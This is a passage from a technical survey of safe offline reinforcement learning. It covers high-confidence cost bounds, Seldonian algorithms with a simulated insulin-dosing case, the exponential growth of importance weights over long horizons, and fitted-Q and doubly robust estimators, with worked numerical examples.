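the lower bound on the mean of Y is (e^(λL) − 1)/λ. On one dataset with 16,384 samples, this bound was within 3.5% of the true value. An empirical Bernstein bound with truncated weights was 13.8% away, and the bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues 25.7%. The rewards in that test were noisy, however, which breaks the assumption of exactly one rewarded action.

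Sakhi and colleagues give upper bounds on "risk", but their costs lie between −1 and 0, so they are rewards with the sign changed. The formula's guarantee therefore doesn't hold for positive costs such as collision counts. If the maximum cost is 1, subtracting 1 from every cost first makes the formula valid, and is equivalent to bounding the shortfall.

The analyst must fix λ in advance, and the choice affects the bound. The paper's experiments used λ = 1/√n, which gives an upper bound of 0.181 in the example. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.139.

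They also prove a PAC-Bayesian version that holds for a whole family of policies at once. Its margin grows with a policy's distance from a reference fixed beforehand. The analyst can therefore choose a policy and bound it on the same data, instead of splitting the log as is usual. Across 200 simulated scenarios, the policies chosen this way had a guaranteed improvement over the logging policy of 26% of the largest possible improvement, and an actual improvement of 37% on the same scale.

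The outcomes for the same harmless policy and the same 2,000 decisions are:

| Method | Applied to | Upper bound | Outcome at limit 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence | weighted cost | 0.219 | No Solution Found |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√n | shortfall | 0.181 | No Solution Found |
| Hoeffding | either | 0.165 | No Solution Found |
| Empirical Bernstein | shortfall | 0.1505 | No Solution Found |
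| Betting, averaged stakes | shortfall | 0.147 | approve |
| Empirical Bernstein | weighted cost | 0.144 | approve |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.1 | shortfall | 0.139 | approve |
| Normal approximation | weighted cost | 0.125 | approve |

The analyst has to choose the method, like the policy, before seeing the data.

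## Separating policy search from the safety test: Seldonian algorithms

The bounds in the previous section hold for a single policy chosen before the analyst sees the test data. Usually, though, an algorithm uses the log to search for a good policy, and the search tends to select policies that by chance look better on it than they are.

Suppose an analyst tests 20 policies that are all just over the cost limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If each policy is tested on its own log, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. On a shared log the chance is lower, because policies that behave almost alike pass or fail together. But the only upper limit on this chance that always holds is the union bound, which is the sum of the individual probabilities, here 20 × 5% = 100%.

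The bound on the best-looking policy is then usually false. If 20 policies have the same true cost and their estimates have independent errors of equal size, the lowest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true cost. The normal approximation adds only 1.645 standard errors, so the upper bound for the policy with the lowest estimate is too low in about 64% of cases. A search over the parameters of a neural network compares far more than 20 policies. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in general, the probability of error is at most δ times the number of policies searched, or 1 if that is smaller.

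### High Confidence Policy Improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues avoid this by never testing on the data they searched. They bound reward from below, but the same steps work for a cost limit:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's upper cost bound U from the test set, once. Return the candidate if U ≤ d, and otherwise No Solution Found.

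Given the training set, the candidate is a fixed policy and the test set is a fresh sample. The probability of a wrong approval is therefore at most δ for every training set, and so at most δ overall. The search can use any method, because a poor search only makes approval rarer. The two sets must be independent, however. If a patient has episodes in both, the candidate is tested on a patient whose data helped select it, so the analyst should divide the log by patient.

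If the search doesn't account for the safety test, the policy it finds will usually fail. Suppose that going fast brings more reward in the fast/slow example. The most rewarding policy within the limit then goes fast with probability 2/3 and has a cost of 0.15. Because that cost equals the limit, the policy passes only about 5% of the time. The search therefore has to leave room for the margin that the test will add. The table shows the results with 2,000 decisions, of which 1,600 go to a test that uses the normal approximation. It assumes that the search uses the true costs.

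| What the search requires | Candidate's probability of going fast | True cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost ≤ 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.150 | 5% |
| cost + test margin ≤ 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.129 | 50% |
| cost + twice the test margin ≤ 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.114 | 95% |

A real search would have to estimate the costs from the other 400 decisions, which cuts the last figure to roughly 77%.

Thomas and colleagues therefore use the training set to predict the bound that each policy would get from a test set of the planned size. If the policy is predicted to pass, its score is its estimated reward. Otherwise its score is the predicted bound, which steers the search towards policies that could pass. In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues also double the margin of the t-test during the search, as in the last row of the table, because overly optimistic predictions so often led the algorithm to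 return No Solution Found.

With few training episodes the search also overfits: it finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. The 2015 remedy is to keep the candidate close to the old policy by mixing the two,

μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s),

where π₀ is the old policy, π is whatever the search proposes, and α is between 0 and 1. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. In the fast/slow example, α = 0.5 keeps the probability of going fast between 0.1 and 0.6, which lowers the largest possible weight from 5 to 3.

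A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts and, for each part, optimizes a policy on the others and scores it on the part left out. In mountain car, the version with an exact bound could improve the policy with 900 episodes, and with 400 when it used cross-validated mixing.

### A constraint on the algorithm

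The 2015 method has one constraint, that reward should not fall below a chosen level. The 2017 preprint and its successor in *Science* in 2019, by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, allow the user to constrain other quantities. They define a Seldonian optimization problem, a name taken from Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. An algorithm a takes a dataset D and returns a solution a(D), here a policy. The designer looks for the algorithm that

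maximizes f(a) subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f measures how useful the algorithm is and g measures undesirable behavior, with positive values unacceptable. An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies the constraint, even if it is not the best one that does.

As before, the probability is over the draw of the data, so the constraint applies to the procedure that turns data into policies, not to any particular policy.

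A cost limit d becomes g(π) = C(π) − d. If the user wants the new policy's cost to be no higher than that of the old policy b, then g(π) = C(π) − C(b), and the old policy's cost needs a bound as well.

The usual alternative is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and maximize the result. Thomas and colleagues object that choosing the right λ requires facts about the environment that the user doesn't have, whereas d is in units the user understands. A search with this penalty also returns a policy no matter how little data it has.

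No Solution Found has to count as acceptable (g ≤ 0), because otherwise no algorithm could meet the constraint when there is little data. (The preprint has g > 0 here, which must be a slip, since it would make returning No Solution Found a violation.) This convention suits cases where an existing policy can stay in use. But if that policy exceeds the limit, returning No Solution Found leaves it in use and still formally satisfies the guarantee.

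Several limits can share one δ. With one limit on collisions and another on hard braking, the analyst can compute each upper bound at δ/2, and by the union bound both hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2017 preprint does this for a statistic that has to stay between −ε and ε. Dividing δ is more cautious than necessary for a yes-or-no decision about a single candidate. A candidate that breaks the collision limit can be approved only by passing the collision test, and the chance of that is at most δ even if the test uses all of δ. The analyst needs to divide δ only to report that both bounds hold.

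Seldonian algorithms need exact bounds. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm, like the "semi-safe" ones of the earlier work, relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed. In a synthetic hiring problem, the preprint's algorithms predicted applicants' ability from their résumés and had to keep the difference in average error between two groups within 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed data on about 500,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. With Student's t it needed about 1,500, and over 2,000 trials it broke the limit less often than the permitted 5%. However, the data in that problem were normally distributed, which importance-weighted costs often are not.

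### The insulin simulation

The main test of the framework on policies concerns type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a person injects an amount of insulin given by

(blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR,

where CF and CR are settings that a doctor adjusts for each person. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, and too little causes high blood sugar, which is less urgent. The experiment used one simulated adult from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal trials.

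The doctor's initial policy drew new settings each day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The algorithm could replace this range with any of 27 smaller ones. The constraint was that a measure of low blood sugar, with larger penalties for lower readings, should not get worse on average. Because each smaller range covers a quarter of the original, a day has weight 4 if its settings fall inside the smaller range and 0 otherwise, however many meals it contains. The algorithm dropped the days with weight 0 and rescaled, so it averaged over the days inside the range, about 45 out of 180. It also used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the variance.

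This algorithm tested all 27 candidates on the whole log instead of splitting the data, because the list was short and fixed in advance. It assigned 1/28 of δ = 0.05 to each candidate and the remaining 1/28 to the bound on the old policy. It then chose the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that passed. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it computed its bounds using Student's t.

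In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar worse, and with about 180 days of data it almost always found a new range that passed. A comparison algorithm took the candidate with the highest estimated reward. Its reward function also penalized low blood sugar, but the algorithm often made low blood sugar worse, and it needed about 75 days of data before it did so less than 5% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently at 100 to 150 days, so the guarantee required extra weeks of data. The preprint puts the data needed for safe improvement at three to six months, and the *Science* paper puts it at one to five months.

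Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Without the patient model, the algorithm sometimes failed, but in well under 5% of trials. The initial range included dangerous settings that the algorithm had to avoid. But the trials used a single simulated patient, and a real patient's consecutive days would probably be related, which would violate the assumption that days are independent.

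The experiment also shows that the safety guarantee depends on the choice of g. The constraint covered only low blood sugar. High blood sugar counted in the reward, so the algorithm tried to reduce it, but with no guarantee. A user who forgot to constrain some harm would get no protection from it, and Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address behavior the user never considered. The framework does make g easier to state. The group's introduction for general readers, UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, points out that a medical researcher can look at blood sugar traces and mark the bad ones without knowing which pump settings cause them. This is an advantage over specifying a safe set of policies, but it helps only with harms that the log records and the user recognizes.

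### Trying again after a failed test

If a candidate fails, the analyst can test another on the same data and still bound the probability of a wrong approval, provided the analyst learns only that the first one failed. The second candidate is then whatever the analyst would have tried after any failure, so it does not depend on the details of the test data, and the union bound applies. After k tries the probability of a wrong approval is at most kδ, so an analyst who wants five tries at an overall 5% can plan for five tests at 1% each. If the analyst looks at the test data, or even at how far U was above the limit, later candidates can be fitted to the test set. The test at 1% then loses its guarantee, and only fresh data will restore it.

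Thomas and colleagues faced this problem with Daedalus, a version of their 2015 algorithm that collects more episodes and tries again. Its δ applies to each round separately. When a policy passes, Daedalus empties the test set before testing another. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test data, even though those data influenced which policy collected the later training data and so which candidates are tested. They recommend Daedalus2 because its test set keeps growing, and they expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative an exact bound is. In their simulations it made no wrong approvals in a gridworld or in advertising, and the rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. These results are reassuring for those tasks, but the 5% limit on wrong approvals is no longer proved once Daedalus2 has changed the policy.

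### Does the split waste data?

The split leaves four fifths of the log for the safety test and one fifth for the search. The smaller test set widens Hoeffding's margin by about 12%. On the full log, testing two policies at δ/2 each would widen it by almost the same amount, and testing 20 at δ/20 each would widen it by 41%. For the policy that goes fast with probability 0.4, the empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted cost rises from 0.144 with 2,000 decisions to 0.149 with 1,600, still just under the limit. Losing data probably harms the search more than the test, since 400 decisions may not be enough to find a good candidate.

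For a short list of existing policies, dividing δ can be the better choice, because the analyst can pick from everything that passes. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) do this in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, for robots that have to work with unfamiliar teammates. They test each of ℓ candidates at δ/ℓ and return the passing one with the highest estimated reward. Dividing by ℓ accounts only for the choice among those ℓ policies, so it is not enough if someone has already picked them out of thousands by searching the same test data.

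Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The analyst lists the policies in a fixed order, tests each at the full δ, stops at the first failure, and returns the last policy that passed. The probability of returning a policy over the limit is at most δ, because the first such policy in the list would have to pass its test, and that happens with probability at most δ. In the fast/slow example, the natural order is by the probability of going fast. With steps of 0.01, the empirical Bernstein bound and a typical log of 2,000 decisions, the procedure ends at a probability of 0.42, without setting any data aside.

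The order matters because an early failure ends the procedure even if later policies are safe. Neural networks have no natural order, but an analyst could create one by finding a candidate on the training set and testing mixtures of it with the old policy, starting with a small α.

Haroon and Fleming aim to select safe episodes from a log and train a policy to imitate them. They choose how many episodes to keep with fixed-sequence testing, as part of Learn-then-Test, a method for choosing an algorithm's settings with a guaranteed error rate. A network trained on comparisons between short clips gives every episode a safety score. The procedure first tests keeping the top 15% of episodes, then larger shares up to the top 70%. The tests use 200 randomly chosen episodes, each with a one-bit label for whether it exceeded the cost budget. The certificate guarantees that at most 25% of the selected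 episodes are unsafe, with δ = 0.1. Only about 30 of the 200 labels fall in the top 15%, and if more than about four of those are unsafe, the procedure stops without a certificate.

It issued certificates on four of the 15 tasks. The policies were within budget on all four, and on eight others that had no certificate. Those eight lacked certificates partly because an episode with a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 counts as fully unsafe. A training set with few unsafe episodes also doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming had to run the policies to certify the policies themselves. An empirical Bernstein bound on the resulting costs certified ten of the 15 on every repetition.

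*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the split between search and safety test but makes better use of the search. It considers a single choice between two treatments. The algorithm finds the policy with the best estimated outcome and all the policies that are nearly as good. Where these policies disagree about a patient, it can abstain and leave the decision to the baseline. Mixing with α pulls every decision towards the baseline by the same proportion, whereas abstention defers to the baseline only where the data are unclear. Abstention also makes an improvement easier to detect, because patients whom the new policy and the baseline treat alike add nothing to the estimated difference between the two policies. Methods based on visit counts apply a similar idea to longer episodes.

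How often the algorithm abstains depends on the size of its bonus for abstaining. Sawarni and colleagues try five bonus sizes, test the resulting candidates on separate data at δ/5 each, and return the first that passes. On synthetic data, they compared this algorithm with two versions of the 2015 method and with a simpler procedure that tests only the policy with the best estimated outcome. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their algorithm's error rate was at or below the intended 5%. With 1,000 or more patients, it improved on the baseline more often and by more than the other methods did, but with 500 or fewer, the simpler procedure did better. Their test uses a normal approximation, so this method is also quasi-Seldonian.

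## Why long horizons weaken importance-weighted certificates

Most of the calculations so far have used episodes with one decision. In longer episodes the weight is a product of many ratios, and the number of logged episodes that a certificate needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Researchers call this the curse of horizon.

### How fast the weights spread out

In the fast/slow example, the ratio for a single decision (2 for fast, 0.75 for slow) has a mean square of 1.25. If the decisions are independent, the mean squares multiply, so over H decisions

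E[w²] = 1.25^H.

The average weight stays at 1, but the mean squared weight grows by a quarter with every decision. This growth doesn't require the decisions to be independent. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that if the mean squared ratio is at most m in every state, the mean squared weight after H decisions is at most m^H. They also prove that when the two policies differ, the variance of the ordinary importance-sampling estimate eventually grows at least exponentially with the horizon, provided that the ratios stay between two fixed positive limits and the environment settles into a stable long-run pattern under the behavior policy.

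Meanwhile, the typical weight shrinks by about 9% per decision in this example, so the median weight after 50 decisions is 0.01. A few episodes with very large weights keep the average at 1. The new policy goes fast at least 20 times out of 50 in 55% of its episodes, but only 0.09% of logged episodes contain that many fast decisions. Any estimate of what happens in more than half of the new policy's episodes therefore depends on about one logged episode in a thousand.

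Suppose the cost is the number of collisions in an episode, and that per decision the limit is 0.15 and the new policy's true cost is 0.11. The last two columns give the number of episodes typically needed for the upper bound from the normal approximation to fall to the limit.

| Decisions per episode | Mean squared weight | Largest weight | Median weight | Episodes needed, whole-episode weights | Episodes needed, per-decision weights |
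|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 290 | 290 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 0.40 | 510 | 145 |
| 20 | 87 | 1.0 million | 0.16 | 4,000 | 460 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.01 | 2.8 million | 65,000 |

Per-decision weights help with early collisions, but late ones still carry nearly the whole product, so the growth remains exponential.

The figures for 50 decisions are too optimistic. At least half of the mean squared weight comes from episodes with 32 or more fast decisions, which occur about once in 60 billion logged episodes. A log of 2.8 million episodes will almost certainly contain none, so its sample variance will be much too small. Exact bounds don't fail in this way, but they need far more data. The empirical Bernstein bound on the weighted cost needs about 240,000 episodes at 10 decisions and 230 million at 20. Truncation and betting don't depend on the largest weight, but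 for costs they work only when applied to the shortfall, where even the normal approximation needs about 107,000 episodes at 20 decisions.

One way to avoid this exponential growth is to propose only small changes to the policy. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that the exponential term stays constant if the largest ratio exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H. In the example, keeping the mean squared weight over 50 decisions at 1.25, its value for a single decision, means the new policy can go fast with probability at most 0.227, instead of 0.4. The analyst can meet this limit by mixing the new policy with the old one, but the improvement that can be certified shrinks as episodes get longer.

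Another remedy is to shorten the product of ratios. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, leave out the ratios from states where the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. If only 10 of the 50 decisions matter, the mean squared weight falls from 70,000 to about 9. The product of the omitted ratios averages 1, so the bias is as large as the covariance between that product and the rest of the weighted cost. But the analyst has to estimate this covariance from the log or use a fitted model to decide which states matter, and either way the upper bound is no longer exact.

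### Is the fault in the estimator or in the data?

Jiang and Xie give an example in which the estimator clearly causes the problem. The environment has one state and two actions. The behavior policy picks actions at random, and the target policy always takes the first action. With 20 decisions per episode, only about one logged episode in a million takes the first action every time, and every other episode has weight zero. Yet a log of 1,000 episodes contains about 10,000 trials of each action, which is plenty to estimate the cost of either. Importance weighting doesn't use the fact that all these trials took place in the same state.

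If the analyst can't assume that different histories lead to the same state, the data are insufficient. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) considers tree-shaped environments, where an action's outcome may depend on everything that happened before it. A patient's response to a drug, for instance, might depend on every earlier dose. Once two histories differ, they never lead to the same state, so what the analyst learns after one history doesn't apply to any other.

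For simplicity, they let all the reward (here, cost) come at the end of the episode. They prove that the variance of any unbiased estimate from one episode is at least

Σₜ E[w²₁:ₜ₋₁ × Var(V(sₜ) | history before t)],

where V(sₜ) is the expected final cost once the observation at moment t is known. With n episodes the bound is n times smaller.

To see where the squared weight comes from, take one history h. The log reaches it about n × Pr(h | b) times, so the estimated chances of what happens next have a variance proportional to 1 / (n × Pr(h | b)). An error in these chances changes the estimated cost of the target policy in proportion to Pr(h | π). The history therefore contributes a variance proportional to

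Pr(h | π)² / (n × Pr(h | b)) = Pr(h | b) × w(h)² / n,

and summing over histories gives the mean squared weight.

Suppose a fast/slow episode can end in one collision, whose probability is 0.2 if the last decision was fast and 0.05 if it was slow. An analyst who knows this can ignore the earlier decisions. If the analyst must instead allow for any dependence on the history, an unbiased estimate has a variance of at least 0.149 × 1.25^(H−1) per episode. Ordinary weighting gives about 0.183 × 1.25^(H−1), so even the best unbiased estimate lowers the variance by only 18%. At 50 decisions, getting the upper bound down to a limit of 0.15 would take about 14 million episodes. A biased estimate could have a lower variance, but bounding its bias would require further assumptions.

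### Weighting by visits instead of histories

The usual model also assumes the Markov property, which means that the next state and the cost depend only on the present state and action. Histories that reach the same state then share the same future, so the analyst can pool them. Jiang and Li show that when histories can merge, the lower bound keeps its form, but a smaller weight, the occupancy ratio, replaces the product. This ratio is how often the target policy visits a state and action divided by how often that pair appears in the log.

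The occupancy ratio is the average of the product weight over all logged episodes that reach the same point. Write d_π(s,a) for the probability that the target policy is in state s and takes action a at moment t, and d_b(s,a) for the same probability under the behavior policy. Summing over all paths that lead to s and a at that moment,

E[w₁:ₜ | s,a] = Σ Pr(path | b) × [Pr(path | π) / Pr(path | b)] / d_b(s,a)

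= Σ Pr(path | π) / d_b(s,a)

= d_π(s,a) / d_b(s,a).

Since the cost at moment t depends only on s and a, replacing the product weight by this average leaves the expected value of the estimate unchanged:

Ĉ_occ = (1/n) × ΣᵢΣₜ [d_π(sᵢ,ₜ,aᵢ,ₜ) / d_b(sᵢ,ₜ,aᵢ,ₜ)] × cᵢ,ₜ.

The fast/slow example has only one state, so the ratio is 2 for every fast decision and 0.75 for every slow one, no matter how late in the episode. The variance is 0.170 × H, and the analyst needs about 290 decisions in total, however the log divides them into episodes. Six episodes of 50 decisions are enough, compared with 65,000 such episodes under per-decision weights.

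Liu and colleagues call this family of methods conditional importance sampling, because each method replaces the full weight with its average given part of the record. Per-decision weighting conditions on the history up to the cost, and occupancy weighting conditions only on the current state and action. Averaging never raises the variance of a single weighted cost, but it can make the weighted costs more correlated, so the variance of their sum, which is the estimate, can still rise.

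In one of their counterexamples, a policy makes two decisions, and one of the two actions earns a reward of 1 each time. Read the reward as a cost. The old policy takes the costly action half of the time and the new one 40% of the time, so the true cost is 0.8. The log contains four equally likely kinds of episode:

| Costly actions in the episode | Whole-episode weighting | Per-decision weighting | Occupancy weighting |
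|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| first only | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| both | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

Here the refinements make things worse, even though the occupancy ratios are exact. The episode with two costly actions has the highest cost but is the least likely under the new policy. Its small product weight of 0.64 offsets its high cost, and occupancy weighting removes some of that offset.

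This matters for safety because the new policy in the example is the safer one. Liu and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting can't do worse than whole-episode weighting if episodes with large weights also tend to have large weighted rewards, which they expect when the target policy is near-optimal. With costs in place of rewards, a good policy tends to produce the opposite pattern, so the guarantee may not apply. But if the same choice is repeated, whole-episode weighting has lower variance than per-decision weighting for up to 10 decisions and higher variance from 11 onwards. By 20 decisions its variance is 28, against 3.2 for occupancy weighting.

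For long episodes, Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the occupancy estimate grows no faster than H². They assume that the occupancy ratios and single-decision ratios have upper limits, and that the visiting probabilities vary smoothly enough between neighbouring states. This growth is modest, because total cost can itself grow in proportion to H. No slower growth can be guaranteed in general. For example, if the first action decides whether every later step incurs a cost, each episode gives an estimate of either zero or twice the true total, and the variance is proportional to H² even with perfect ratios.

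Per-decision weighting achieves this rate only under much stronger conditions. One sufficient condition is that later costs are discounted fast enough to offset the growth of the weights. If the largest ratio is 2, each step's cost would have to count at most half as much as the previous step's. Such discounting makes little sense for collisions, since a crash at the fiftieth decision is as bad as one at the first.

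### The price of the ratio

The environment's unknown dynamics cancel out of the product weight but not out of the occupancy ratio, because how often a policy visits a state depends on those dynamics. The analyst therefore has to estimate the ratio from data. Counting visits may be enough when there are only a few states, but continuous readings from a car or a patient hardly ever repeat, so the analyst has to choose a class of functions and search for the ratio within it. Later methods do this and put intervals around the result, but the intervals depend on how well the class fits.

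Liu and colleagues show that with a learned ratio the mean squared error is of order H² × (1 + ε), where ε is the mean squared error of the ratio. The error still grows polynomially with H, but the estimate is now usually biased. More episodes won't remove the bias unless they also improve the ratio.

The certificate also comes to rely on the Markov property, which the product weight doesn't need. Suppose an episode has two decisions and ends in a collision only if both are fast, perhaps because the first one overheats the brakes. The new policy chooses fast with probability 0.4 each time, so its cost is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, over the limit of 0.15. In the log, 4% of episodes end in a collision, and the product weight of 4 gives the correct 0.16. If the log doesn't record brake temperature, an analyst who treats every decision as the same state gives these collisions a ratio of 2 and gets 0.08.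 That estimate is below the limit, so more data makes it more certain that the policy will be wrongly approved.

Adding the previous action to the state would fix the problem in this example, since the ratio for two fast decisions in a row is again 4. But as the state includes more history, the occupancy ratio gets closer to the product weight, and the curse of horizon gradually returns.

### What the log must contain

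Many methods instead learn a value function, which gives the expected remaining cost from each state and action. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that evaluating the target policy can still require exponentially many episodes, even when the log visits everything the target policy visits and the function class contains the true value function. Their examples have two actions and complete episodes from a single behavior policy, and the largest occupancy ratio grows only polynomially with H.

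Most states occur at most once in the log, and the function class may be unable to distinguish two states that have equal values but lead to different states. The analyst can then do no better than merge them. In the merged environment, the target policy can appear to drift towards states that rarely appear in the log. In one example, the largest ratio is of order H³ in the true environment but exponential in H in the merged one.

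Stronger assumptions restore polynomial guarantees. The standard one is Bellman completeness, which requires that if any function in the class is used as a guess at the remaining cost after the next step, working back one step gives a function that is also in the class. Jiang and Xie show that the error then depends on the largest occupancy ratio instead of the largest product weight. They also point out that enlarging the class can break this assumption, so switching to a larger neural network doesn't necessarily make the certificate more trustworthy.

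*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2025, revised 2026) does not assume completeness. It assumes complete episodes from a known behavior policy, a log in which no policy's occupancy ratio exceeds C, and value functions that are linear in d known features for every policy, not just the target. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about C⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes are then enough to keep the error within ε, where H is the number of decisions per episode. This number is polynomial but large. With 50 decisions, H⁷ alone is about 780 billion, whereas the mean squared weight in the fast/slow example is 70,000. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so a real problem may need far less data, but it is no use for setting a practical sample size.

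*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the target policy's value function is linear. Its error bound depends on how well the log represents the target policy in a simplified environment that describes only how the features change from step to step. The bound holds above a minimum sample size that the theorem doesn't specify, and it includes a remainder that vanishes only in large samples. An analyst therefore can't use it directly as an exact bound, though it does explain when the method works.

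All these guarantees involve quantities that the analyst usually can't compute. The analyst can compute product weights from the recorded probabilities and see when they are too uneven to support a certificate. But the largest occupancy ratio depends on the unknown environment, and a log may lack the states that would show it to be large.

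## Model-based and doubly robust cost estimates

An analyst can avoid importance weights by fitting a model of the environment to the log and simulating the target policy in that model. This estimate varies much less from log to log than an importance-weighted one, but it inherits the model's errors. A doubly robust estimate starts with the model's estimate and uses importance weights to correct it.

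### Learning the environment

The analyst fits the probability of each next state and the expected cost for every state and action, runs the target policy in the fitted model many times, and averages the costs. Small errors in the fitted model add up over many decisions. Suppose a car's brakes fail with probability 0.003 at each decision, and every later decision then costs 1. Over 50 decisions the expected cost is 3.5. If the fitted probability is 0.001 instead, the estimate is 1.2. With 100 decisions the gap grows from 2.3 to 8.7, because an error at one step affects the cost of all the steps after it. In general, if the model assigns probability ε to the wrong next states at each step and no decision costs more than 1, the error in total cost over H decisions can reach about εH²/2.

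In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) distinguish two sources of model bias. The log may have no data for some state and action, so the model's prediction there is a guess. Or the analyst may have chosen a model class that doesn't include the real environment. More episodes from the same policy reduce the first bias only if that policy sometimes takes the missing action, and they never remove the second. Jiang and Li add that the size of this bias is generally impossible to estimate from the data, so they don't trust purely model-based values for safety decisions.

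### Fitted Q evaluation

The analyst can also skip the simulator and learn the cost-to-go directly. Q(s,a) is the expected remaining cost after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. Fitted Q evaluation learns it by repeated regression:

1. Set Q₀ to zero everywhere.
2. For each logged decision, with cost c and next state s′, compute the target y = c + Σ π(a′|s′) × Qₖ₋₁(s′,a′).
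3. Fit Qₖ by regression, predicting y from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for k = 1 to H, then average Σ π(a|s₁) × Q_H(s₁,a) over the logged starting states.

After k rounds, Qₖ predicts the cost of the next k decisions. In the fast/slow example, the first round gives 0.20 for fast and 0.05 for slow, and the second adds the new policy's expected cost of 0.11 to each. The method needs no action probabilities from the log.

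The regression does need the right state. In the earlier example, a collision happens only if two decisions in a row are fast, and the log omits brake temperature. In the log, 20% of fast second decisions end in a collision, because the old policy's first decision was fast 20% of the time. The regression fits that 20% rate and applies it to a policy whose first decision is fast 40% of the time. With a separate regression for each decision, the estimate is 0.08, but the true value is 0.16, and a longer log does not correct the error.

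Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced this procedure, with discounted costs, in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check limits while learning a policy. Their algorithm repeatedly learns a policy that minimizes the main cost plus a penalty on each constraint cost, then uses fitted Q evaluation to estimate the policy's constraint costs and adjusts the penalties. On a simulated frozen lake, the learned policy kept the chance of falling into a hole below the limit of 0.1. In a car-racing game with images as states, early policies broke a limit on braking, but the final mixture of policies met that limit and another on lane position.

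Le and colleagues speak of certifying the constraints, but their algorithm compares a point estimate with the limit, with no margin and no separate test data. Their error bound multiplies the regression error by a factor that grows with the horizon. With a discount of 0.98 per decision and an unavoidable fitting error of 0.001, the bound on the error in total cost is at least 0.7. The bound also includes the worst mismatch between the log and future states, and neither this mismatch nor the fitting error can be computed from the log. In *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes*, Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) classify fitted Q evaluation as a plug-in method, meaning that errors in its intermediate estimates carry over directly to the result. They add a doubly robust correction with large-sample guarantees. Other methods put intervals around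 estimates from fitted Q evaluation, under further assumptions.

### The doubly robust estimate for one decision

Let q(s,a) be the true expected cost of an action and q̂(s,a) the model's prediction. The model's estimate for the target policy in state s is V̂(s) = Σ π(a|s) × q̂(s,a). The doubly robust estimate adds the weighted error of the model on the logged decision:

Ĉ_DR = V̂(s) + w × (c − q̂(s,a)).

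It is right on average in two separate cases. If the recorded probabilities are correct, w × q̂(s,a) averages V̂(s) over the logged actions. The model then cancels, and what remains is the ordinary weighted cost wc. If instead the model is correct, c − q̂(s,a) averages zero for every action, so a wrong weight does no harm. When both are wrong, with ŵ the weight the analyst used and w the true one, the bias is

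E[(ŵ − w) × (q − q̂)],

the average product of the two errors.

The typical log of 1,000 decisions has 40 collisions among 200 fast decisions and 40 among 800 slow ones. If the model wrongly predicts a collision rate of 0.05 for both speeds, its own cost estimate is 0.05. The correction from the fast decisions is (40 × 2 × 0.95 − 160 × 2 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.06, and the correction from the slow ones is zero. The doubly robust estimate is therefore 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, which equals the true cost.

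In the first section's example of wrong records, the old policy's recorded probability of going fast was 0.2, but the real probability was 0.1, and ordinary weighting settled near 0.07. With the same records, the doubly robust estimate still settles at 0.11 if the model is accurate, but at 0.08 with the bad model.

The model's quality also affects the variance, which for a single state is

E[w² × Var(c|a)] + Var(w × (q̂ − q)).

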